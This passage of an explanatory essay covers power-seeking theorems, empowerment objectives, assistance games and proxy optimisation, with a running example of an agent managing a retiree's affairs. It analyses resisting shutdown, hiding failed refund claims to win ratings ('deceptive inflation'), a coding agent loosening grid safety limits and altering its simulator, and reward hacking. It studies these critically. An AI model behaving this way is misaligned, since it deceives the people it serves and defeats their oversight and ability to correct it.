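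Turner and colleagues get the same two numbers in their own example, along with one in between for a state from which the agent can visit a neighbouring state but has to come back every other step. The POWER of that state is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. They also prove that if two states lead to each other in one step, their POWER can differ by no more than $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. In Ruth's case, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, that limit is 0.01. So buying the seaside flat would barely lower her POWER if she could sell it at any time for what she paid, but a commitment she cannot undo can lower it much more.

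### Why most goals favour keeping options open

An action seeks power, in this framework, if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternatives. The next question is how often such an action is also the best one for the goal at hand. Let $A$ be Ruth's yearly reward in the seaside flat, $K$ her reward for the year with her money in the account, and $M$ her yearly reward in the better of the two later flats. Waiting is best when

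$$(1-\gamma)K + \gamma M > A.$$

Because $A$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it lies below the left-hand side is the average of the left-hand side. That average is $(1-\gamma)/2 + 2\gamma/3$, or $1/2 + \gamma/6$. For an agent that cares only about the next year, waiting is best for half of all goals. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the share is 65%, and it approaches two thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

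For a very patient agent, the two-thirds share doesn't depend on the rewards being evenly spread. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the three flats in six ways. The seaside flat gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the later flats gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues' general proof relies on a similar symmetry. If the agent's options on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of all its options on the other, the larger side is optimal for more reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure, because a switched-off agent has no options left. Agents that maximise their average reward also tend to head for the larger set of possible final states.

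Turner and colleagues were examining a warning from several researchers that highly capable agents might seek power over people. Others had dismissed this as reading human instincts into machines, but the theorem shows that the tendency can arise without such instincts. The random goal can also represent what Ruth wants when her agent doesn't know what that is. The average then measures how well she could do from each state, and the theorem gives her agent a reason to keep her money in the account.

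That reason is weaker than it looks, because "most goals" means most possible reward functions, not the goals people are likely to have. If nine in ten retired teachers want to live by the sea, waiting is a mistake for nine in ten of them, even though it is best in four of the six arrangements. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends heavily on the goals one averages over. If the only goal considered is to be in a state with no way out, that state has the highest POWER.

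The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which trained agents seldom have. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for later work, and they made no claim about when power-seeking by large AI systems would become plausible. Their model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. But Ruth's agent may know the price of a flat without knowing about the damp, and it cannot use a flat it never hears of. The theorem thus explains why options tend to be useful to an ideal planner, but it does not show that a particular agent will gather them or that Ruth will gain from the ones it does gather.

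### Keeping pace with other agents

Other people besides Ruth have agents, and some agents may serve nobody, so the case for acquiring influence can be made in terms of competition. In many board games, an extra move never hurts a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

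Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, borrowed the name for his *strategy-stealing assumption* about the long-run future. The assumption is that if an AI system whose goals conflict with ours finds a good way to gain influence, people who start with similar resources and have AI of their own could use an analogous strategy. They would gain a similar amount of *flexible* influence, which they can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds, people who begin with most of the world's resources can keep roughly their share of influence without first working out what they want the future to be like.

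This approach requires an AI to know little about its user. Even if it understands nothing about her, it can look for plans that would help with a wide variety of long-term goals. Christiano has in mind an instruction closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company". The AI would apply its own knowledge of which resources matter, including knowledge the user lacks.

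Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation and examines how it fails. It can fail because people also want to enjoy the present. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and a rival AI with 10%, and both can earn 10% a year, but the people spend enough to reduce their own growth to 8%. After fifty years their share has fallen to 78%. Christiano suggests comparing only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run, so that those who care less about it end up with less influence over it. This is reasonable for people who have thought the matter through, but less reassuring if they would have cared more on reflection, or if, as he also fears, they hand their resources to an AI only because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

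It is also unclear whether every strategy can be copied without specifying a goal. A rival AI with a fixed aim takes only what that aim requires, rather than seeking influence in general, and can destroy the rest. If its plan depends on ruining the climate, people cannot use a similar plan, because a ruined climate would leave them little worth controlling.

Another difficulty is that if Ruth's agent obeys all her instructions, including the mistaken ones, it will fall behind agents that never have to obey anyone. Christiano proposes that it instead serve what she would want on reflection, such as really being in control and well informed, whether or not she can tell that she is. But such an agent might conclude that on reflection she would want it to keep running, and so resist her attempt to switch it off. Christiano expects a well-calibrated agent that overruled its user in this way to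 be right on average. However, the agent would then be relying on an estimate of what is good for her, which flexible influence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Very long horizons

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values, because it "simply needs to empower us". His use of "empowerment" covers wealth, health, knowledge and social status as well as the formal measure in bits. He reasons that the further ahead people plan, the more alike their plans become, because whatever someone wants in a thousand years, she first has to stay alive, learn things and build up resources.

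Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V(w_t)$ how good that state is by a person's own values, and $P(w_t)$ how much power she has in it. Cannell claims that the plan that maximises $\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)$ approaches the plan that maximises $\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)$ as the discount factor $\beta$ approaches 1. He states this for a wide class of values, without a proof, and accepts that it fails for a person who wants to die. He adds that people's values drift, so errors in any model of them compound over time, while power remains useful. He also thinks the values that depart furthest from seeking power are the most likely to change, and that an AI that locked in a mistaken version of them could do great damage.

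The replies under Cannell's post dispute nearly every step of its argument. On the point about drift, one commenter replies that the values Cannell expects to change are the ones that decide whether a powerful civilisation is worth having. Charlie Steiner compares the development of a person's values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but too many rivers lead to the ocean, which is power, and water that reaches it keeps no trace of where it began. He argues that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his spending that power on anything, and would most prefer to turn him into someone who wants power for its own sake.

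Cannell responds that an AI far more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them itself than to make them keener to earn it. He also denies that it would have any reason to alter their long-term goals, though he allows that it might want to make them more patient. This may hold for a vastly superhuman system, but it offers less protection to Ruth, whose agent has ordinary investments to work with. The easiest way for the agent to increase her savings may well be to persuade her that she doesn't need to see her daughter so often. Another commenter compares two cases. An AI could spend Monday accumulating resources and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing someone into wanting more power, so that she gathers more from Tuesday onwards. The commenter could not see how the formula would approve of the first and reject the second.

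Other objections concern how far ahead the AI looks. It may neglect the future if its horizon is short, or never let anyone spend their money if its horizon is too long. One commenter cites the hovering copilot in Du and colleagues' landing game as evidence that too much empowerment can work against what a person wants. Cannell replies that the game is too short to test his claim. He argues that if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing, landing safely would maximise her empowerment. That seems right about the hovering, but nobody has run such a game to test the prediction.

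Cannell concedes that an agent maximising empowerment would always choose long-term power over a good meal, and gives this as the reason for the "almost" in his title. He suggests that some apparent spending actually converts one resource into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends builds social ties. For the rest, he would combine learned human values for the short term with empowerment for the long term.

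The concession is bigger than it sounds, because the whole benefit to a person can lie in the few steps where the two plans differ. Suppose Ruth is saving only for a long stay with her daughter ten years from now. An agent that maximises her wealth at the end and an agent that wants her to have the stay will act identically for nine years. In the tenth, only the second agent pays for the trip. Over a hundred years they would agree for ninety-nine. The plans converge in the sense that they differ in an ever smaller share of their steps, but the first agent still never pays for the trip. Ruth also doesn't have a hundred years. Cannell recognises that death cuts human horizons short, and he looks to a future in which people upload their minds to computers and become potentially immortal.

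### Owners who disagree about everything except money

Long before this debate, economists had a precise argument for pursuing means rather than ends. Irving Fisher's separation theorem gives conditions under which all of a firm's owners want it to maximise its market value, however much their tastes differ.

Suppose a firm has two owners, and each owner's share of its cash is £100. The firm can pay the cash out today or buy a machine that will turn each £100 into £120 next year. One owner wants to spend everything now and the other is saving for next year. Anyone can borrow or lend at 10% interest. Both owners want the firm to buy the machine. The impatient owner can then borrow £120/1.10, or about £109, against next year's income, which is more than the £100 he would have received today. The patient owner will have £120 next year, instead of the £110 she would have had by lending out her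 £100.

In general, if $c_0$ is what an owner spends this year, $c_1$ what she spends next year and $r$ the interest rate, she can afford any combination for which

$$c_0 + \frac{c_1}{1+r} \le W,$$

where $W$ is the present value of what she owns. A higher $W$ leaves every earlier combination within reach and adds new ones. Her tastes affect which combination she picks, but the firm's manager doesn't need to know them. If the same conditions held for Ruth, her agent could simply make her as rich as possible, and the choice would dominate every alternative whether she wanted to travel this year or next.

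The theorem's conditions are demanding. If the impatient owner can borrow only at 25%, next year's £120 is worth £96 to him today and he would rather have the cash. At any borrowing rate above 20%, the manager has to know what the owners want. A pensioner with no salary may well face such rates. Influence fits the theorem even less well, because there is no market where Ruth could exchange a seat on the residents' committee for a flight.

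The theorem also assumes that owners care about the firm only for the money it brings them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that it fails when a firm does harm in making money and its owners cannot use that money to undo the harm. They concluded that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare instead of market value. For example, a factory might be able to earn an extra £1 million by dumping waste in a river its owners care about. If cleaning the river costs £400,000, the owners can pay for it from the profit and keep £600,000, so maximising value still suits them. If the cleaning costs £5 million, or the damage cannot be repaired at any price, they would rather the factory had never dumped the waste.

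An agent that manages a person's affairs will often meet such cases. Suppose Ruth lets a small flat to an old friend at a low rent. Her agent could replace the friend with a tenant who pays £2,000 a year more, and it should if its objective is to increase her resources. Ruth can spend the £2,000 on anything she likes, but she can't buy back the friendship with it. The reasoning behind acquiring flexible means is that she can decide later which ends to use them for, but by then she has already lost something she valued as an end.

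### How much risk to take with the money

An instruction to increase someone's money is also incomplete whenever the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Ruth's agent has £10,000 of her savings and can make the same bet ten times, with a 60% chance of winning each time. A win returns double the stake, and a loss returns nothing.

Staking a fraction $f$ of the money on a bet multiplies Ruth's expected wealth by $1 + 0.2f$. This is largest when $f$ is 1, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything on every bet. Ruth then keeps any money only if all ten bets win, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. In that case she has more than £10 million, and her expected wealth comes entirely from this outcome.

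Economists usually describe caution by means of a utility function, which gives each amount of wealth a number for how much it is worth to the person. With logarithmic utility, doubling her money is worth the same to Ruth whether she starts rich or poor. The agent then chooses $f$ to maximise

$$0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest when $f$ is 0.2. *Relative risk aversion* measures how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of her wealth. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. For a more cautious person with a relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of wealth $W$ is $-1/W$, and the best stake is about 10%.

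| What the agent maximises | Stake on each bet | Average savings after ten bets | Median savings | Savings after four wins and six losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 100% | £61,900 | £0 | £0 |
| Logarithmic utility | 20% | £14,800 | £12,200 | £5,400 |
| Utility with risk aversion of 2 | about 10% | £12,200 | £11,600 | £7,800 |

Four or fewer wins happen about one time in six. All three agents consider only Ruth's money, but they treat it very differently. Which of them serves her best depends on what she needs the money for, so it can't be determined from the amount alone. If she needs most of the £10,000 for next year's rent, even the 20% stake is reckless. But she might reasonably want the agent to stake more if her life depends on an operation that costs far more than she has.

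Markets can sometimes remove this dependence. If Ruth could sell or insure each risk at a known price, the market value of her savings would reflect that risk, and she could choose her own exposure afterwards. But nobody offers her such a price for a bet her agent has already placed. Scoring an agent by its average final balance over many runs of a simulated business has the same problem, because it rewards gambles that few people would take with their only savings.

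### Handing over the means

The calculation for the deposit account gave Ruth an average reward of 2/3 because it took the better of the two flats for every goal she might have, which assumes that whoever makes the final choice knows her goal. If the agent has to buy one of the flats without finding out which she prefers, her average reward is 1/2, the same as she would have had by the sea. The extra option is worth something only if her preferences affect the choice, so the agent must eventually learn them or let her choose.

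Suppose the agent means to let Ruth choose, but there is some chance $h$ that the money never reaches her, perhaps because the agent has tied it up in schemes that only the agent can run. If that outcome is worth 0 and Ruth is very patient, the expected value of waiting is $(1-h) \times 2/3$. This is better than the seaside flat only if $h$ is below one in four. A wider choice of flats would justify a larger risk, but even with a hundred flats the limit is just under one in two.

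Ruth would find it hard to estimate $h$ by watching the agent. Cannell accepts that an agent devoted to empowering others would begin by gathering power for itself, as a selfish one would, and that for a long time people could not tell the two apart by what they did or said. He calls this probably bad news and suggests inspecting how agents work inside and testing them in simulated worlds where the difference would show up sooner. Keeping the money in Ruth's name throughout is a simpler precaution, but it doesn't protect influence that rests on other people's trust in the agent, because that trust doesn't pass to Ruth when she dismisses the agent.

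Cannell also thinks that people would not need to correct or override an AI that really aimed to empower them. A commenter, JenniferRM, asks what such an AI would do if she decided after five hundred good years that she had lived long enough. Cannell answers that it would try to prevent her death, as would any properly aligned AI. JenniferRM replies that if she has to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get something she might validly want, then people do need to be able to correct it.

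Resources that reach the principal can still fail to help her if she cannot direct them. Another commenter on Cannell's post describes an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each of her actions would make an enormous difference, so her empowerment in bits would be vast, but she would not know which action led to which outcome. Ordinary wealth can put its owner in nearly the same position when it consists of contracts and investments she does not understand.

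More ordinary mistakes matter too. If Ruth picks the better of the two later flats with probability $q$, her average reward is $\tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-q)$, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3. At 90% accuracy she averages 0.63, and at 50% she does no better than with the seaside flat. If an estate agent talked her into the worse flat more often than not, she would be worse off on average than if her own agent had bought the seaside flat on the first day.

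## Aiming at welfare itself

An agent that gathers money and influence for Ruth leaves undecided how to use them. Its developers could instead make her welfare its objective. The agent would then pay for the visit as soon as the visit was worth more to her than the savings. It would keep her old friend as a tenant if the friendship mattered more to her than £2,000 a year. It would still save money and protect her options, but only as far as it expected this to improve her life.

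The agent can aim at what is good for Ruth before it knows what that is, just as a doctor can aim to cure a patient before making a diagnosis. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a formal model on this idea. Its robot has one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. The paper rejects the simpler plan of letting a robot infer what a person wants and then adopt those wants. Under that plan, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn that they want coffee and then want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help them.

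### An assistance game with two goals

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward that depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the agent has only a probability for each possible value. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each of them, that maximizes the expected reward.

Suppose Ruth has two weeks of holiday. She wants to spend either both weeks with her daughter, or one week with her daughter and one by the sea, in either order. She books one week, and the agent then books the other. She and the agent each score 1 if she gets the holiday she wants and 0 otherwise. At the start, the agent thinks the probability that she wants both weeks with her daughter is $b = 1/4$.

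Ruth books a week with her daughter, and the agent has to work out what this means. Suppose it assumes that she books as she would if she were arranging the whole holiday alone. If she wants both weeks with her daughter, she is certain to start with her daughter. If she wants one of each, she is equally likely to start with either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants both weeks with her daughter is now

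$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is 0.4. The agent therefore books the sea, and Ruth doesn't get the holiday she wanted. Booking the sea herself would not have helped. Whenever $b$ is below one third, nothing she can book will get her two weeks with her daughter.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found this problem in a game with the same structure, where a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. They call the robot incorrigible in the short term, because the person has no action that would correct it. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly rational person who wanted one week of each would start with her daughter half the time.

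The agent can solve this by taking into account that Ruth knows it will respond to her choice. If she had wanted a week by the sea, she could have booked it and left no doubt about the other week. Since she booked a week at her daughter's instead, she probably wants both weeks there, and the agent books the second one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning lets the agent identify the person's goal in a single step and gives an optimal pair of policies, whatever the agent believed at first.

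But people don't always choose with the agent in mind. If Ruth wants one week of each and books without thinking about the agent, half the time she will start with her daughter and end up with two weeks there. With the same one-in-four starting probability, an agent that reads her bookings as signals then gets the holiday right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the agent that takes them literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry that the agent that reads signals is still more responsive to what the person does. Once Ruth knows how it interprets her bookings, she can get either holiday, which the literal agent never allows. This reply is good for an assistant she uses every day but weaker when a stranger is making a first booking.

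Larger games are much harder to solve because the agent has to plan for future events and for what it might believe after each of them. Finding exact solutions is infeasible in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their solution assumes the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which real people and machines cannot do.

### Asking, deferring and keeping options open

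An agent in an assistance game doesn't need to be told to learn what the person wants, because learning this raises the agent's own reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it knows nothing more about $\theta$, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50, because 90 of one item would be worth only 45 on average.

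Now suppose the person first makes two items herself while the robot watches. If she makes two of whichever she prefers, the robot can make 90 of the same item, and its output is worth 67.5 on average. Knowing $\theta$ exactly would raise this only to 67.8, so her one small choice gives the robot almost all the information it can use.

The person also has a reason to teach. When $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to choose informative demonstrations over efficient ones. They also found that informative demonstrations worked better in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, though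 a program played the person's part.

A similar calculation explains why the agent would let Ruth overrule it. Suppose it thinks that selling her piano would be good for her with probability $p$, in which case she gains 10 points, and that otherwise she loses 10. It can sell the piano at once, which is worth $10(2p-1)$ on average. Or it can propose the sale and let her decide. If she judges correctly with probability $q$, whether the sale is good or bad, proposing it is worth

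$$10\,[\,pq - (1-p)(1-q)\,] = 10(p+q-1).$$

The proposal is better by $10(q-p)$, so the agent needs no separate rule requiring modesty. It defers to Ruth as long as it considers her judgement more reliable than its own guess that the sale is a good idea.

The weakness of this argument is that $p$ is the agent's own estimate. An agent with a bad model of Ruth may be 99% sure about the piano and sell it without asking, just when she most needs to stop it. How much the agent defers therefore depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and the objective alone doesn't guarantee a good match.

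Uncertainty about welfare also gives the agent a reason to keep options open, but only while they may be useful. If the agent is unsure which flat Ruth wants and expects to find out, it will leave her money in the deposit account. Once she makes clear that she wants the seaside flat, the agent will buy it. An agent that maximises POWER would still prefer to keep the money in the account, because its measure averages over goals that Ruth doesn't have. The best argument for aiming at welfare is that the agent acquires means when they help and gives them up when they have served their purpose.

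### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

The argument assumes that what Ruth wants is among the possibilities the agent considers. If her welfare includes something that no value of $\theta$ represents, the agent can watch her for years without discovering it. A score built from ratings or questionnaires has the same limitation. In practice, developers who aim at welfare will train on a partial measure of it. This problem is separate from the risk that the agent mistakes a means for an end.

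Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the consequences of such a gap. The state of the world consists of $n$ features, and the person's utility rises with each of them. The agent's proxy objective includes only $k$ of the $n$ features and rises with each one it includes. Every feature uses up resources, and a cost function that rises with each feature determines which combinations are feasible. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

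They prove that if the agent keeps improving the proxy until it settles at a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy. That would improve the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The agent would do this without any hostility towards the missing features, because they use resources it can spend on something else.

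The recommendation system with four attributes shows how much utility can be lost this way. In the paper's version, the person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and a state is feasible if their squares add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only advertising revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and zero diversity and community well-being, for a total of 14.1.

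The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a version with two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. Let $x$ be Ruth's comfort and $y$ her time with people she loves. Her welfare is $x + y$, and a state is feasible if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best Ruth can do is about 3.32 each of comfort and companionship, for a total of 6.64. The agent's developers can measure comfort but not companionship, so they train it on $x$ alone. The table follows one path the agent might take if Ruth starts with 3 of each.

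| Stage | Comfort | Companionship | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The agent uses up spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It begins to trade companionship for comfort | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It trades further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Comfort is as high as possible | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent helps Ruth, and her welfare comes within 1% of the best possible. Then it sacrifices more and more of her time with other people for ever smaller gains in comfort, and the score keeps improving.

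### When a partial measure does harm

Driving the missing features to their minimum doesn't always leave the person worse off. If Ruth starts with 2 of each feature instead of 3, the agent still ends at 4.25, slightly better than her initial 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which harm is certain. They require that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that when this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, provided that some missing feature can fall low enough.

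Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the final proviso. Ruth's example satisfies compactness wherever she starts, yet she gains if she starts with 2 of each, because her companionship can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −1, for instance because loneliness was worse than having no company, she would end with about 3.3 and lose.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace Ruth's welfare function, $x+y$, with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state in the same order, and the agent does her the same kind of damage. But no state has a utility below 0, so compactness fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

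Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every state that is best for the person, at least one of the missing features is above its minimum. An agent that fully optimises the proxy will therefore never reach the best state. In Ruth's case, the best state includes 3.32 of companionship, so Minimal Balance holds. But this doesn't show that she would have been better off without the agent.

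*Actual Balance* does show this. It requires that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The best Ruth can do without any companionship is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if she starts at 6 and fails if she starts at 4. Neither condition requires utility to be a precise quantity, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance needs only a best state or states.

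Whether maximising a partial measure harms someone therefore depends on how well off she already is in the respects it omits. Someone who is cold, hungry and alone might gain a great deal from an agent that maximises only her comfort. Ruth, who has friends and a daughter, has more to lose. Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded. He also stresses that these results concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the damage begins, and an agent that Ruth uses for a year may never go beyond the stage described in the second row of the table.

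### How much a capable agent would need to know

More information about what Ruth values might keep the agent out of the lower rows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They consider objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses whatever scores best.

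They define catastrophic performance using a threshold between two cases. In the first, a robot with randomly set controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen objective and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance below the threshold is catastrophic, so the danger comes from competence. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that would have revealed the risk.

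In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others. A share $q$ of outcomes is safe, and each outcome has a probability $a$ of being one that the agent can bring about. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $V$, its objective must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

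bits of information about what the designer really wants. The part in brackets reflects how much it takes to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by $a$ multiplies this, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to provide enough alternatives.

The size of this number depends on how rare safe and attainable outcomes are. If both $q$ and $a$ are one in a million and $V$ is 90%, the minimum is about 17 million bits, or two megabytes, about the size of a photograph. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and test results, and they suggest that describing one could take terabytes. A contingency plan might then have to list millions or billions of such outcomes.

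The calculation also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that Ruth enjoyed a week with her daughter in May can guess that she would enjoy one in June. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a single value, and argue that grouping won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is doubtful for broad groups. Ruth can visit her daughter in many ways, and a cancelled train rules out only some of them. The theorem is a good reason not to fix a capable agent's objective permanently, but it doesn't establish how much information a real objective would need.

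They also prove that a very rough objective can be useful to a less capable agent, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Start with the policies that someone who knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes would consider equally good and better than the rest. The agent may favour some of these over others, but it pays a penalty for straying from an even mixture:

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - (\text{distance from the even mixture}).$$

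The number $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. If the uninformed policies differ in quality, then however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than those policies. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether to ring Ruth on Saturdays or Sundays. Even one bit of information about which day she prefers will help, and an agent that can only choose between the two days can't misuse it. But the theorem doesn't specify which proxy to use or how far to limit the agent.

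### Ratings from someone who saw only part of what happened

An objective can also be wrong because the people rating the agent see only some of what it did. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and developers fit a reward function to those comparisons and train the agent on that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the raters see only part of each example, the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

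Suppose Ruth's agent can claim a refund from an airline, with an even chance of success. A refund is worth 10 points to her. A failed claim loses her 6 points, or 8 if the agent hides the failure, because she then misses the deadline for an appeal. She rates the agent on its monthly report. When the report doesn't mention a refund, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent failed and hid it, and a 75% chance that it never tried. She therefore estimates an expected loss of 2 points.

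| What the agent does | Real value to Ruth | How it looks to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and reports the result either way | 2 | 2 |
| Claims and hides a failure | 1 | 4 |
| Doesn't claim | 0 | −2 |

An agent trained on her ratings learns to hide failures. It would learn to report them only if she thought at least three in four empty reports meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues analyse a similar example in which an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. In their simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

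They call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*. The agent gets better ratings by leading people to overestimate it more than they otherwise would. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices something of value to stop people underestimating it. If Ruth assumes that any bill she hasn't heard about is unpaid, her agent will send her long daily accounts that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that gets the best ratings but isn't optimal must show at least one of these faults, compared with an optimal policy that gets lower ratings.

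One remedy is to include what the raters can see, and what they conclude from it, in the model used to interpret their ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that if the ratings contain enough information to determine what the rater wants, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

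The ratings don't always contain enough information. When the refund arrives, Ruth's report looks the same whether or not the agent was prepared to hide a failure, so nobody can tell from her ratings how much she would mind a failure being hidden. A reward function that favours the secretive agent may fit all her ratings perfectly. Lang and colleagues also assume that the agent can't directly control what the rater sees. Real agents may be able to, which could make them even harder to assess. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing, but leave such cases out of their analysis.

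### Updating, stopping early and staying close

The damage in the comfort example came from pursuing one fixed measure without limit, so an obvious remedy is to change the measure or impose a limit. If the agent had to leave Ruth's companionship at 3, it would stop at the second row of the table, with her welfare at 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent restricted in this way can't overoptimise, because any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a gain in welfare when the features missing from the proxy are held constant.

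They also consider updating the proxy at regular intervals. The *sensitivity* of a feature is how much utility the person gains per unit of resources spent on it. In the third row, where Ruth has 4 of comfort and 2 of companionship, a unit spent on companionship raises her utility four times as much as a unit spent on comfort. The process converges on the best state if each new proxy covers the most and the least sensitive features, the agent holds everything else fixed, and the utility and cost functions satisfy further assumptions about their shapes.

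Neth objects that this solution requires the designer to measure every feature at some point and to know how much the person cares about each one. A designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Holding the unmentioned features constant is just as difficult if nobody can observe them.

Stopping the agent early requires less than measuring companionship, because Ruth only has to notice that her life is getting worse and switch the agent off. Neth considers this remedy plausible but points out that the effects may take time to appear and that Ruth's life may be getting worse for other reasons. The agent also has to let her switch it off. If it controls the reports she relies on, as in the refund example, she may not notice the decline.

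A third approach is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary conditions. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. They call a reward function a good proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that a familiar *base policy* produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

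The correlation makes it possible to guarantee an improvement if the agent doesn't stray too far. Let $\chi^2$ measure how much more or less often each combination of situation and action occurs than under the base policy, as an average of squared proportional changes. Suppose the agent raises the average proxy reward by $g$, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward, measured in the same way, then rises by at least

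$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and every combination becomes either 50% less common or 50% more common, $\chi^2$ is 0.25 and the true reward is certain to rise if $g$ is more than 0.4. A change of this size can raise the proxy by at most 0.5, so the guarantee applies only if the change achieves more than 80% of the largest possible gain. With a weaker correlation, that percentage is higher.

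Developers who use RLHF already penalise the agent for choosing different actions from the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising it for reaching different situations as well, because one unusual action can have lasting consequences. If Ruth's agent differs from her previous adviser only in signing a single twenty-year contract, its actions will look almost identical to his, even though the contract changes her circumstances. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, agents with a penalty based on situations scored higher on the true reward than the base policy.

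An agent that behaves much like Ruth's old adviser can't be much more useful than he was, and its usefulness depends on how good he was. If he never asked about her daughter, the agent may manage her money a little better but still neglect the visits.

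## When rewarding a means helps and when it replaces the goal

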